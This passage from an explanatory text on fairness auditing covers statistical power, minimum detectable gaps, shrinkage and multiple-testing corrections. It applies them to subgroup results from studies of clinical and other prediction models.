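| Over 80 | 50 (950) | 15 (190) | 78.0% (83.3%) | −5.3 | −17.0 to +6.5 | 6 of 15 (57 of 190) | 5 of 35 (102 of 760) |

The row gives the number of readmissions as well as the number of patients, because a large subgroup can still have very few readmissions. In the Shanghai study, the most urgent category had 4,453 visits but only five returns. The model caught four of the five, and the 95% interval for the share of returns it would catch ran from 37% to 97%.

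These are the same patients whose p-value of 0.40 led the auditor to report that the model was unbiased with respect to age. The row shows that the best estimate is about five extra errors per 100 patients over 80, and that the data are also consistent with anything from six fewer to 17 extra. The model missed 40% of readmissions in this group and 30% among everyone else, but the group had only 15 readmissions, too few to show whether that difference is real. The auditor could add the minimum detectable gap, which is the smallest gap the audit was likely to find. A hospital that would use the model to send patients home without follow-up has good reason to test it on more patients over 80 first.

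## What small subgroups can and cannot reveal

The interval for the hospital's patients over 80 is wide because the test data include only 50 of them. An auditor can work out in advance which gaps the test is likely to detect in a subgroup of that size and which it will probably miss.

### Power for a 10-point shortfall

In an invented example, a model is 80% accurate overall but only 70% accurate for one subgroup, and an auditor tests 50 cases from that subgroup. To simplify the calculation, the auditor treats the overall accuracy as a fixed number and approximates the distribution of results with a normal curve.

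The first step is to find which results would be significant. If the true accuracy were 80%, the observed accuracy would have a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 0.0566. With the usual cut-off, the test reports a shortfall if the observed accuracy is more than 1.96 standard errors below 0.80:

0.80 − 1.96 × 0.0566 = 0.689

But the true accuracy is 70%, so the results actually vary around 0.70, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 0.0648. The second step is to find how often they fall below 0.689:

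(0.689 − 0.70) / 0.0648 = −0.17

About 43% of a normal curve lies below −0.17, so the power is 43%. The audit is more likely to miss this 10-point shortfall than to find it. With 30 cases, the same steps give a power of about 30%.

Reversing the calculation gives the number of cases needed for 80% power:

n = ((1.96 × s₀ + 0.84 × s₁) / gap)²

Here s₀ is the standard deviation of individual results if the null hypothesis is true (0.40 at 80% accuracy), and s₁ is the standard deviation at the subgroup's true accuracy (0.458 at 70%). The 0.84 is the point below which 80% of a standard normal curve lies. Detecting a 10-point shortfall requires 137 cases, and detecting a 5-point shortfall requires about 530.

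| Cases | Power, 5-point shortfall | Power, 10-point shortfall | Power, 20-point shortfall | Minimum detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12% | 30% | 74% | 22 |
| 50 | 16% | 43% | 90% | 17 |
| 137 | 32% | 80% | over 99% | 10 |
| 530 | 80% | over 99% | over 99% | 5 |

The one-sample t-test does somewhat worse because it estimates the spread from the subgroup's own results, which vary more at 70% accuracy than at 80%. With 50 cases, its power to detect the 10-point shortfall is only about 32%. Correcting for tests on many subgroups lowers the power further.

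Small audits also exaggerate the gaps they find. With 50 cases, the result is significant only if the model is right about 34 or fewer, an observed shortfall of at least 12 points. The audit can therefore detect the true 10-point shortfall only when chance makes it look bigger. On average, the significant results would show a shortfall of about 16 points.

### Two mistakes in calculating power

The first mistake is to count every patient in a subgroup when only some are relevant to the error being measured. An auditor can learn how often a model misses readmissions only from patients who did return to hospital. These patients are called positives, and they made up 15 of the 50 patients over 80. The minimum detectable gap in this subgroup is about 16 percentage points for accuracy, but about 34 for the share of readmissions missed. The model misses 30% of readmissions among everyone else,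 so it would have to miss about 64% among the over-80s for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Bias in a subgroup is much harder to detect when the event is rare. Detecting that a model catches 70% of readmissions in a subgroup, when it should catch 80%, takes 137 readmissions. If 30% of the subgroup's patients are readmitted, the auditor needs about 460 patients, and if 5% are, about 2,740. Detecting a difference in the false alarm rate depends in the same way on the number of patients who were not readmitted.

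The second mistake is to calculate power from the observed gap after the test. Some researchers do this to explain a non-significant result, but the calculated power is only the p-value in another form. If the observed gap is 1.96 standard errors, the p-value is 0.05. If the true gap were the same size, half of all repeated audits would find a larger, significant gap, so the calculated power is 50%. The hospital's p-value of 0.40 always corresponds to a power of about 13%, whatever the subgroup's size. Every non-significant result therefore appears to come from a test with low power, even when the audit was large and the true gap is zero.

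A power calculation adds information only if the auditor chooses the gap for a reason independent of the test results, such as the harm a gap of that size would do. The auditor can then do the calculation before or after the test.

### Speech recordings in a Parkinson's study

*NeuroSift for Task-Aware Quality Assurance of Multimedia Data* (Islam, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents software that checks recordings people make at home for Parkinson's disease assessments. In one task, participants read a few sentences aloud, and a model rates the recording as poor, borderline or good. The researchers compared the model's ratings with those agreed on by three human raters.

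The model made 7 errors in 44 recordings from one sex (15.9%) and 13 errors in 57 recordings from the other (22.8%). The difference was not significant, and Islam and colleagues described the model's performance as comparable for men and women.

The difference is 6.9 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.159 × 0.841 / 44 + 0.228 × 0.772 / 57) = 0.078

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −8 to +22 points, and the p-value is about 0.39. The model could be slightly better for the second group, or it could make more than twice as many errors for it. If the first group's true error rate was 16%, the second group's would have to be about 41% to give the audit an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a difference between 16% and 23%, the researchers would have needed about 500 recordings from each sex.

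The direction of the difference also depended on how the researchers defined an error. When they counted borderline recordings as good, the model made 4 errors in the first group and 1 in the second, a difference that wasn't significant either.

These counts may be slightly wrong. They add up to 101 recordings and 20 errors, but the test set had 100 recordings, and the overall accuracy figures imply about 18 errors. Correcting the counts would barely change the interval.

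Islam and colleagues wrote that the comparisons should be read as preliminary, not definitive, evidence of fairness because some subgroups were small and others were combined. They also acknowledged that having few participants from minority groups reduced statistical power. These caveats describe the data much more accurately than the word "comparable" does.

### A benchmark with known disparities

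In a real audit, nobody knows which non-significant results miss a real gap. *KAISEN* therefore used synthetic data, simulating 12,000 patients for each of 16 disease-prediction tasks. Its results describe how audits behave but give no information about real patients.

The study compared groups on the share of true cases that the model caught and the share of other patients that it wrongly flagged. It defined disparity as the largest difference between any two groups on either rate. Disparity by age averaged 0.113, or about 11 percentage points, and was not significant in any of the 16 tasks. But the smallest age group had only about 30 true cases, and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect was 0.33. The researchers concluded that the result was not evidence of equal performance across age groups.

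The disparity between the sexes was 0.034, which was also not significant in any of the 16 tasks. The researchers had added no disparity between the sexes to the data. An audit that reported only significance would have given the same result for sex as for age, even though it could not be used to determine whether there was a disparity by age.

A larger disparity can also be harder to establish because a group has fewer positives. The disparity for race was 0.274 but was significant in only 11 of the 16 tasks, with about nine positives in the smallest racial group. The disparity for food security was smaller, at 0.185, but was significant in all 16 tasks, with 123 positives in the smaller group.

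The problem was worse for combinations of characteristics. The disparity across combinations of race and insurance was 0.703, and the smallest combination had three positives. The study's formula gave a minimum detectable gap of 1.02, but two rates can differ by at most 1. The researchers did not test these combinations and reported the figures only as descriptions.

These minimum detectable gaps are rough. For 12 of the 15 single characteristics, the observed disparity was below the stated minimum, yet seven of those 12 disparities were significant in all 16 tasks. That would be very unlikely if the true minimums were so high. The formula uses only the positives in the smallest group, but the largest disparity may be between bigger groups or in the rate of false alarms. The significance tests also combined three simulated sets of patients. If the 0.33 minimum for age refers to one set, combining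 three would lower it to about 0.19, still well above the observed 0.113.

*KAISEN* also divides each observed disparity by its minimum detectable gap and finds that this ratio predicts significance better than the disparity alone (rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.56). This is expected because the minimum detectable gap is a multiple of a standard error, which makes the ratio a rescaled test statistic. The ratio therefore has the same weakness as power calculated from the observed gap. Reporting the minimum detectable gap and the number of positives separately is more useful to readers.

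### Tests that adapt to subgroup size

The usual formulas can also make results from very small subgroups look far too precise. The standard error of a proportion is √(p × (1 − p) / n), which is zero when p is 0 or 1. A model that refuses both members of a two-person subgroup would therefore seem to have a refusal rate of exactly 100%, with no uncertainty.

Ferrara and colleagues show this with census records often used to train models that predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. One subgroup contained two girls under 18. The usual 95% interval for its gap in favourable predictions ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is too narrow for an estimate based on two people. Resampling the data gave the same interval, because new samples drawn from two identical results are identical too.

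Their procedure counts the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside the subgroup and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which starts from a prior distribution that treats every rate of favourable decisions as equally plausible. The test updates this prior with the four counts, draws many possible values of the gap from the updated distribution, and takes the middle 95% of them as a credible interval. It reports a violation if the interval excludes zero.

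For the two girls, the credible interval ran from −19.0 to +48.8 points, which much better reflects how little we can learn from the data. It extends so far upwards because this prior has the same effect as adding two imaginary members to the subgroup, one with a favourable decision and one without, and these count as much as the two real ones. Under another prior, which Ferrara and colleagues based on the training data, the interval ran from −24.0 to +1.4 points. For a subgroup of 210 people, the choice of method hardly mattered.

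The procedure cannot create information that the data lack. Ferrara and colleagues describe a resolution limit, the smallest disparity that could be significant in a subgroup of a given size. In the smallest subgroups, even the most extreme disparity falls below it. Suppose that a model refuses all n members of a subgroup. Under the flat prior, the upper end of the 95% interval for the subgroup's acceptance rate is

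1 − 0.025^(1/(n + 1))

To establish a disparity, this upper end must be below the acceptance rate for everyone else. If the model accepts 10% of other people, 34 refusals are just too few because the upper end is still 10.0%, but 35 refusals lower it to 9.7%. This is why the earlier discussion of the pass rule gave a minimum of 35 people. The minimum rises to 71 if the model accepts 5% of others, and to 367 if it accepts 1%. A scholarship programme with a 1% acceptance rate could therefore turn down all 300 applicants from a subgroup without the test finding a violation.

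Reaching this limit makes a significant result possible, but not necessarily likely. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulated data in which a model caught 85% of positives in a large reference group and 70% in certain small subgroups. The test detected this gap of 15 percentage points in about 9% of runs when a subgroup had 5 positives, 52% when it had 30, and 95% when it had 120.

In the same experiment's main benchmark, the test also certified a gap in about 7% of the subgroups that had none. A significant result in a subgroup with five positives is therefore almost as likely without a 15-point gap as with one. The paper recommends treating a subgroup without a certified gap as unresolved.

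### More cases or merged subgroups

Adding test cases is the most direct remedy, but halving the minimum detectable gap takes about four times as many cases. Passing an equivalence test with a narrow margin can take even more.

Auditors can review fewer cases by sampling the subgroup deliberately. If patients over 80 make up 5% of a hospital's patients, a random sample must include about 2,740 people to contain 137 of them, but the hospital could select those 137 directly. It would then have to weight the cases when calculating the overall score, since the sample would contain too many older patients. A small hospital may not have 137 patients over 80 and would then have to combine several years of records or work with other hospitals. A gap in data combined from several hospitals might not exist at each one.

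When auditors can't find more cases, they often merge subgroups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that evaluators tend to leave out very small subgroups or put them into a category such as "other", even if their members have little in common.

Islam and colleagues combined everyone who was not White into one group, because only 46 of the 1,444 people in their study identified as Black or African American and 45 as Asian. The merged group was large enough to reveal a significant difference in errors on the speech task (p < 0.01), which separate tests might have missed. But the result does not show which of the combined groups the model served worse, or whether it served all of them worse.

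Merging subgroups can also hide a gap, because high and low accuracies average out, as they did for younger and older women in an earlier example. Even without such cancellation, merging can reduce power, which depends roughly on the gap multiplied by the square root of the number of cases. Suppose 50 patients over 80 have a 10-point shortfall, and an auditor merges them with 450 patients aged 65 to 80 who have none. The number of cases rises tenfold, but the gap shrinks to one point. The product falls from about 71 to 22, so the test is much weaker. Merging helps when the subgroups have similar gaps, which is hard to check when each is small.

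### Borrowing from other subgroups

A hierarchical model is a compromise between separate estimates and a merged one. It keeps a separate estimate for each subgroup but moves it towards the average, and it moves the estimates with the least data furthest. Statisticians call this shrinkage, or borrowing strength. In its simplest form,

smoothed gap = weight × observed gap + (1 − weight) × average gap

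weight = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps across subgroups, and SE is the standard error of the observed gap.

In a hypothetical audit, the true gaps have a mean of zero and a standard deviation (τ) of 3 points. One subgroup has 50 cases, a standard error of 5.7 points and an observed gap of −15 points. The weight on the observed gap is 9 / (9 + 32), or 0.22, so the smoothed gap is −3.3 points. With 1,000 cases and the same observed gap, the standard error would be about 1.3 points and the smoothed gap would be −12.7 points.

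Averaged over many subgroups of 50 cases, this reduces the typical error from 5.7 points to about 2.6, because most large gaps observed in small subgroups are mainly chance. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* uses a related method, which fits a regression to all the subgroups together. Results for women and for people over 80 can then inform the estimate for women over 80. The paper reports that this was considerably more accurate than separate estimates, especially for small subgroups, and gave reliable results even for some with fewer than 25 cases.

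But the subgroup with the observed gap of −15 points may really have a 15-point shortfall. Its separate estimate has a 95% interval from about −26 to −4 points and a p-value of 0.008, so the gap is statistically significant in an ordinary test. The hierarchical model's smoothed estimate has an interval from about −8.5 to +2 points, which includes zero and excludes −15. If the shortfall is real, smoothing would replace a correct significant result with a non-significant one.

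Researchers have described the same risk in educational assessments, where some subgroups within a state have very few pupils. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found that heavy smoothing improved the coverage of the intervals for these subgroups, but increased the error of the estimates when the information was borrowed from a source unlike the subgroup. Its own method adjusts the amount of borrowing to how similar the source and subgroup are, although similarity is hard to judge with very few cases.

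*Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) studied clinical trials, where a treatment may work differently for different patients. The researchers expected shrinkage to cause more bias in subgroups whose true effect differed from the overall effect, so they reported errors separately for the 29 such subgroups among the 150 in their simulations. Evaluations of smoothed fairness audits should do the same, because an average over all subgroups mostly reflects those with little or no gap, rather than the ones the audit is meant to find.

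Machine learning gives a specific reason to doubt the main assumption, that small subgroups resemble large ones. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that models often improve their average accuracy by making predictions for broad groups, and so apply the majority's pattern to small groups that behave differently. Such a model could perform worst for small, unusual subgroups. An auditor who then smoothed the results would understate the gaps that the model's own smoothing had caused.

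Auditors also have to decide how much to smooth. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) treats this as an unsettled practical question and proposes checking the choice with a form of cross-validation, which tests estimates against data held back from the calculation. Unlike the criteria statisticians commonly use, this method can compare smoothed estimates with unsmoothed ones. It is a sensible check on the whole set of estimates, but it can't give much reassurance about a subgroup with 20 cases, because there are few to hold back.

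A hierarchical estimate is most useful when reported next to the unsmoothed one, with the value of τ stated. A reader of the invented audit would then see both −15 and −3.3 points and know that the difference comes from assuming that true gaps are usually small. The smoothed figure could help the auditor decide which subgroups to test further, but it would be a poor basis for clearing a subgroup that had shown a large shortfall.

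### Evidence on how the system decides

If a subgroup is too small for its results to show whether the model is biased, an auditor can examine the system itself. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends looking at the structure of the decision procedure, the features it uses, the causal path from a protected characteristic to the outcome, and documented practice. For instance, a rule that deducts points for an employment gap may disadvantage people who took parental leave. An auditor can see this by reading the rule, without waiting for hundreds of decisions.

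Complex models rarely have rules that people can read, so auditors use indirect methods. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes an "Equal Treatment Inspector", which calculates how much each feature contributed to each of the model's decisions, then trains a second model to predict a person's group from only these contributions. If the second model predicts better than chance, the first model reaches its decisions differently for different groups. This can reveal unequal treatment even when outcomes are equal, for example if one feature favours a group and another harms it by the same amount.

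Small samples also limit the inspector, because this second model needs enough people from each group to learn from. A positive result may not indicate bias. For example, patients over 80 have more existing illnesses than younger patients, so a good readmission model would probably give those illnesses more weight in its predictions for them.

An examination of the system can also miss a real problem. *KAISEN* tested a method that changes suspected proxies (features that partly reveal a patient's group) and measures how much the predictions move. The method also checks for errors in the recorded outcomes. When the researchers gave it the right features, it identified the situation correctly in all 144 cases. They then gave it unrelated features in 48 cases where the model did cause a disparity. It reported no material disparity in 36 of them and attributed the disparity to errors in the recorded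 outcomes in the other 12. Nothing in the output indicated that it had examined the wrong features.

Despite these limits, an auditor can use this kind of evidence to decide what data to look for beyond the original test set. In the Parkinson's study, one of the main features behind the speech ratings was how closely a speech-recognition transcript of the participant's words matched the sentences on the screen. Islam and colleagues note that speech-recognition software has well-documented racial disparities and that their data contain little African American Vernacular English. The software may therefore transcribe some speakers' words incorrectly and lead the model to rate good recordings as poor. The study had only 46 Black participants, too few for the subgroup scores to show whether this happens. But an auditor could test the software separately on a large collection of recordings from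 Black and White speakers, who need not have Parkinson's disease or have taken part in the study.

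## What changes when many subgroups are tested

An audit rarely tests just one subgroup. Suppose a model has no real gaps and an auditor tests 20 subgroups, each with the usual cut-off of 0.05. Each test has a 95% chance of avoiding a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 avoid one is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

The auditor therefore has a 64% chance of reporting at least one gap that doesn't exist. With 5 tests the chance is 23%, and with 100 it is over 99%. When there are no real gaps, the smallest of 20 p-values is below 0.034 in half of audits, so an auditor who reports only the worst subgroup's p-value will often seem to have found a real gap.

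Real subgroups overlap, which usually makes at least one false alarm somewhat less likely than if the tests were independent. Overlap also tends to make false alarms occur together, because an unlucky run of predictions for women over 80 also lowers the scores for women and for people over 80.

### How intersections multiply the tests

An audit by sex (two values), ethnicity (five) and age band (four) has 11 subgroups based on a single characteristic. Subgroups that combine two characteristics, such as Asian women, add 38 more, and those that combine all three add 40, which makes 89 tests. If the test data include 2,000 people, the subgroups that combine all three characteristics contain 50 people each on average, and many contain far fewer.

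Ferrara and colleagues point out that the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of characteristics, which leaves most subgroups with little data. Combining ten yes-or-no characteristics produces 1,024 subgroups. In the synthetic patients of *KAISEN*, a single characteristic typically had two to five subgroups, but each of the three combinations of characteristics had 8 to 14, and the smallest of these had only 30 to 45 patients.

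Cherian and Candès tested COMPAS on combinations of race, sex and age. Their paper gives the number of subgroups as 58 in one place and 48 in another. With 58 independent tests at the 5% level and no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 95%. They argue that finding some disparities among so many subgroups is unsurprising, and that an audit should instead try to locate the severe ones.

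### Three corrections

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value must be at most 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025, to count as significant. This keeps the chance of at least one false alarm, known as the familywise error rate, at 5% or less, however the tests are related.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never flags fewer subgroups. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 / m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05 / (m − 1), the one after that with 0.05 / (m − 2), and so on. The auditor stops at the first p-value above its threshold and flags only the subgroups before it.

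The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. The auditor again sorts the p-values and compares the one in position i with 0.05 × i / m. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that meets its cut-off and flags that subgroup and every subgroup with a smaller p-value, including any that missed their cut-offs.

The table applies all three to eight invented p-values. The Bonferroni cut-off is 0.0063 throughout.

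| p-value | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | All three |
| 0.007 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 0.024 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 0.040 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 | None |
| 0.130 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 | None |
| 0.400 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 | None |
| 0.750 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | None |

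Without a correction, the auditor would flag five subgroups. Bonferroni flags one, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg four. The third subgroup narrowly misses its own Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off, but the procedure flags it because the fourth subgroup meets its cut-off.

Benjamini-Hochberg suits an audit that will investigate each flag, since a few false ones do limited harm. It needs more assumptions than the other two, because some kinds of dependence between the tests can break its guarantee. Cherian and Candès prove that the guarantee holds in large samples if the subgroups don't overlap or if each case is scored 0 or 1. Their proof assumes that the comparison score is known in advance, but in their tests on census data, the share of false flags stayed well below the 10% limit even when they estimated that score from the same cases. Tang and colleagues prove a similar result for their violation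 certification, but only for subgroups that don't overlap. Both proofs assume that no subgroup is a vanishingly small share of the population, so they give little assurance about tiny intersections.

### What a correction costs

Every correction makes real gaps harder to detect. In the earlier power calculation, an audit with 137 cases from a subgroup had an 80% chance of detecting that the model's accuracy for that subgroup was 70% instead of 80%. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 subgroups, the observed accuracy must be at least 3.02 standard errors below 80% to be significant, instead of 1.96, and the chance of detecting the gap falls to about 47%. Raising it back to 80% would take about 255 cases. With 50 cases, the correction lowers the chance from 43% to 14%.

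This matters most when an auditor treats a non-significant result as a pass. Suppose an audit uses independent tests to compare 20 subgroups of 137 cases each with a fixed score of 80%. The table shows how often the auditor would report no significant gap in any subgroup.

| Model | No correction | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| No gaps | 36% | 95% |
| A 10-point shortfall in one subgroup | 8% | 51% |

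The correction reduces false positives for the fair model, as intended, but the biased model then also shows no significant difference in any subgroup about half the time. A clean result like this is almost five times as likely for the fair model as for the biased one without the correction, but less than twice as likely with it. After correction, a clean result is therefore much weaker evidence that the model has no such shortfall.

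A developer could exploit this by testing more subgroups, including ones nobody was worried about, such as patients grouped by the day of the week they were admitted. With 100 tests, the power to detect the same 10-point shortfall drops to about 31%. Holm's procedure doesn't help much when only one subgroup has a gap, because the smallest p-value still has to meet the Bonferroni cut-off. Benjamini-Hochberg helps only when several subgroups have gaps, since each small p-value loosens the cut-off for the next.

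For small subgroups, a correction can make a significant result impossible. In the earlier example of a model that accepts 10% of other people, the test that Ferrara and colleagues use needs a subgroup of at least 35 people to produce a significant result. A Bonferroni correction for 20 subgroups raises that minimum to 63.

Permutation tests also limit how small a p-value can be. *KAISEN* shuffled its data 5,000 times for each test, so its smallest possible p-value was about 0.0002. With more than 250 tests, the Bonferroni cut-off would be lower than that, and no gap could be significant. *KAISEN* used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across 240 combinations of a disease and a characteristic.

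Adding subgroups can also dilute a summary score. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a measure called "significant excess", which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of a gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. The measure averages this distance over all subgroups. If one subgroup's interval runs from −14 to −4 points and the intervals of four others include zero, the average is 4/5, or 0.8 points. If the auditor splits those four into 39 smaller subgroups whose intervals still include zero, the average falls to 0.1 although the model is unchanged.

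### When every subgroup has to pass

Testing many subgroups has the opposite effect when the auditor wants to claim that every gap is within the tolerance margin. The null hypothesis is that at least one gap equals or exceeds the margin. The auditor runs the equivalence test on each subgroup at the usual 5% cut-off and makes the claim only if every subgroup passes.

The auditor needs no correction for multiple tests when claiming that every subgroup's gap is within the margin, provided that every subgroup must pass its own test at the 5% level. If one subgroup's gap is really outside the margin, that subgroup passes its test at most 5% of the time, and requiring the others to pass as well cannot raise the probability of a false claim. Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle because the null hypothesis is a union (at least one gap is outside the margin) and rejecting it requires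 an intersection (all the tests must reject).

Fair models pay for this protection. If a model has a 90% chance of passing in each of 20 independent subgroups, its chance of passing in all of them is

0.90²⁰ = 0.12

To have a 90% chance of passing in every subgroup, a model needs about a 99.5% chance in each one. With a margin of 5 points, a standard deviation of 0.4 and no true gaps, that takes about 1,260 cases per subgroup, compared with about 690 for a 90% chance in a single subgroup. A subgroup with fewer than about 175 cases can't pass at this margin, so one such subgroup would make it impossible to support the claim for all of them.

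A developer therefore has a reason to test fewer subgroups or merge the small ones, whereas under the pass rule it gains by testing more. Under either rule, someone other than the developer should set the list of subgroups before the audit begins.

The exemption from correction covers only the claim about all the subgroups together. If the auditor publishes a list of the subgroups that passed, each entry is a separate claim. Consider the case where 20 independent subgroups all have gaps exactly at the margin, with enough data for each to have a 5% chance of passing. The list would then contain at least one false entry 64% of the time. Cherian and Candès therefore limit the chance of any false certificate across all the subgroups. They ran one simulation with a 10% limit, in which the subgroups were overlapping ranges of a single variable. Of the ranges that should have been certified, their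 method certified only about 15% with 100 cases and 71% with 1,600.

### Searching for the worst subgroup

When there are too many subgroups to list, an auditor can use an algorithm to search for the one with the largest or most significant gap. An ordinary p-value for that subgroup would be far too small, because it doesn't account for the other subgroups the algorithm considered. The auditor has to compare the gap with the most extreme one that chance would produce in any of those subgroups.

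*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) describes a method called Conditional Bias Scan, which searches for subgroups affected by bias. The auditor first names a protected class, such as Black defendants. The method estimates what result each member would have had if the model treated them like similar people outside the class. It then looks for the subgroup whose actual results differ most from these estimates, scoring each candidate by how much better an explanation that assumes bias fits the data than one that assumes none.

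Checking every subgroup would take too long, so the scan finds the best set of values for one characteristic at a time. A characteristic with four values has 15 possible sets, but a mathematical shortcut finds the best one by examining at most seven. The scan repeats this for the other characteristics until the score stops rising, then starts again from random points in case it has missed a better subgroup. It calculates a p-value by comparing its highest score with the highest scores from permuted data with no bias.

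In COMPAS, the scan found that the racial gap in false positives was largest among men. Among men who did not reoffend, the system rated 44% of Black men and 19% of other men as high risk, a difference of 25 points. For Black defendants as a whole, the difference was 22 points. Risk scores predicted reoffending about equally well for defendants under 25 and for older ones, but this broad comparison hid a problem that the scan found. Men aged 25 or over with no more than five prior offences reoffended less often than younger men with similar scores and records.

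Cherian and Candès instead calculate bounds that hold for every subgroup's gap at the same time. They resample the test data many times, scale the error in each subgroup's estimated gap to allow for subgroup size, and record the largest scaled error from each resample. The 95th percentile of these largest errors sets the width of the bounds. An auditor can then look at all the results, pick any subgroup and still rely on its bound. The method is less strict than Bonferroni because it accounts for overlap between subgroups.

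With 20 independent subgroups, two-sided bounds of this kind would be about 54% wider than ordinary confidence intervals. For the hospital's 50 patients over 80, the interval of −17 to +7 points would become about −23 to +13. The guarantee is also approximate in small samples. In one simulation, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held 81% of the time with 200 cases and 88% with 1,600.

Their COMPAS audit shows why the number of flags can mislead. When they looked for subgroups whose high-risk ratings were correct less often than average, the method flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Each subgroup contains the next, so the three flags may reflect one problem.

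### FairTree

A newer method, described in *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026), adapts techniques for finding exam questions that are unfairly hard for some test-takers. It tests whether the model's errors vary with each recorded characteristic and applies a Bonferroni correction. If any result is significant, it splits the cases at the point of greatest difference and repeats the process in each part.

One version of FairTree uses a "fluctuation test", which can handle age without dividing it into bands. It sorts the cases by age and keeps a running total of how far each error is from the average error. If the model errs in the same way at every age, the total stays near zero. If it scores younger people too low, the total drifts steadily until the cases reach the age where the problem ends. A second running total, of squared errors, shows whether the predictions are more erratic for some people.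 The other version shuffles the cases, as in an ordinary permutation test.

Debelak simulated a model that grades essays from 1 to 4. When there were no real differences between groups, both versions of FairTree raised false alarms in about 5% of datasets or fewer. He then compared FairTree with SliceLine, an existing search tool, on datasets of 500 essays in which a smaller group's average error differed from everyone else's by a quarter of a grade. The table shows how often each method reported a problem.

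| Size of the smaller group | Fluctuation test | Permutation test | SliceLine, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32% | 19% | 5% |
| 100 | 91% | 28% | 3% |
| 250 | over 99% | 34% | 36% |

The fluctuation test worked well with 100 essays from the smaller group, but with 50 it missed the difference about two-thirds of the time. SliceLine at its default setting found nothing in any of these datasets, or in datasets of 1,000 essays with a difference of 0.4 grades, which the fluctuation test always detected. But with the tuned setting, SliceLine reported a problem in 94% of the datasets that had 100 essays and no real difference.

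### What an empty search result means

When a search finds nothing, it shows that no subgroup it examined stood out more than chance could explain. This is evidence only against gaps the search would probably have found. SliceLine's default result was the same whether or not the model was fair, so it gave no information about fairness.

FairTree may also be unable to find the affected subgroup, because it starts by testing one characteristic at a time. In the earlier example of a model that does badly on older women and younger men, accuracy is the same for each sex and each age group, so FairTree would find nothing to split on and stop, however much data it had. It did find a simpler interaction in Debelak's simulations, where the model penalized only boys who wrote on one topic, because the penalty also lowered the overall averages for boys and for that topic.

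Conditional Bias Scan can stop at a subgroup that isn't the worst one. It also depends on estimates of how the model would treat similar people outside the protected class, and Boxer and colleagues warn that poor estimates during the permutation step make the scan more likely to accept the null hypothesis of no bias when it is false. No search can find a subgroup defined by a characteristic that wasn't recorded.

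An auditor can measure some of these limits by planting a gap of known size in the test data and checking whether the search finds it. Debelak did this with census data by shifting a model's predictions for people under 25. Repeating this for subgroups of different sizes would give the minimum detectable gap of the whole search, which the auditor could publish when the search finds nothing.

### Chest X-rays and skin lesions

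In two clinical studies from 2026, correcting for multiple tests made little difference to one audit and reversed the conclusion of the other. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) examined a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They used a clustering algorithm to sort images into 15 groups by their visual features and the model's predictions. They defined the groups on one set of images and tested them on another set of 22,281, so chance patterns in the test data could not affect how the groups were chosen.

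After a Bonferroni correction, accuracy in 11 of the 15 groups differed significantly from accuracy on all the other images. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the groups. Among 17 ordinary subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age or type of X-ray, accuracy differed significantly in eight and had a narrower range. Most groups contained many hundreds or thousands of images, so large differences easily remained significant after the correction.

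Some of these differences follow from how the algorithm formed the groups. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model predicted an enlarged heart for nearly every image, so it correctly identified 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the others. Its 61% accuracy mostly reflects how often those positive predictions were right, not how well it serves a recognizable kind of patient. Another group, in which pacemakers were common, more clearly suggests a kind of patient the model serves less well, since its accuracy there was 76%, compared with 87% overall.

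The non-significant results need as much care. In one group the model caught 39% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall, but the estimate could be off by 18 points in either direction. Bissoto and colleagues also report that only one group had a significantly different AUC. Yet they give another group an AUC of 0.79 (interval 0.77 to 0.81), compared with 0.86 overall. A Bonferroni correction would not normally make such a clear difference non-significant, so the reported count may be wrong.

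The skin-lesion study had far less evidence. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to distinguish four kinds of lesion and tested it on smartphone photographs. They trained it five times from different random starting points and compared its results for women and men in each run. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four diagnoses.

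Shakir and colleagues found that macro-F1 was 8.51 points higher for women than for men, with a p-value of 0.0153. This was the smallest p-value among the four measures they tested, so Holm's procedure multiplied it by four. The adjusted value was 0.0613, above the usual 0.05 threshold. An auditor who treated non-significance as a pass would have reported that the model performed equally well for both sexes. Shakir and colleagues called the result an observed difference, not an established disparity, and wrote that their subgroup findings were not evidence of parity.

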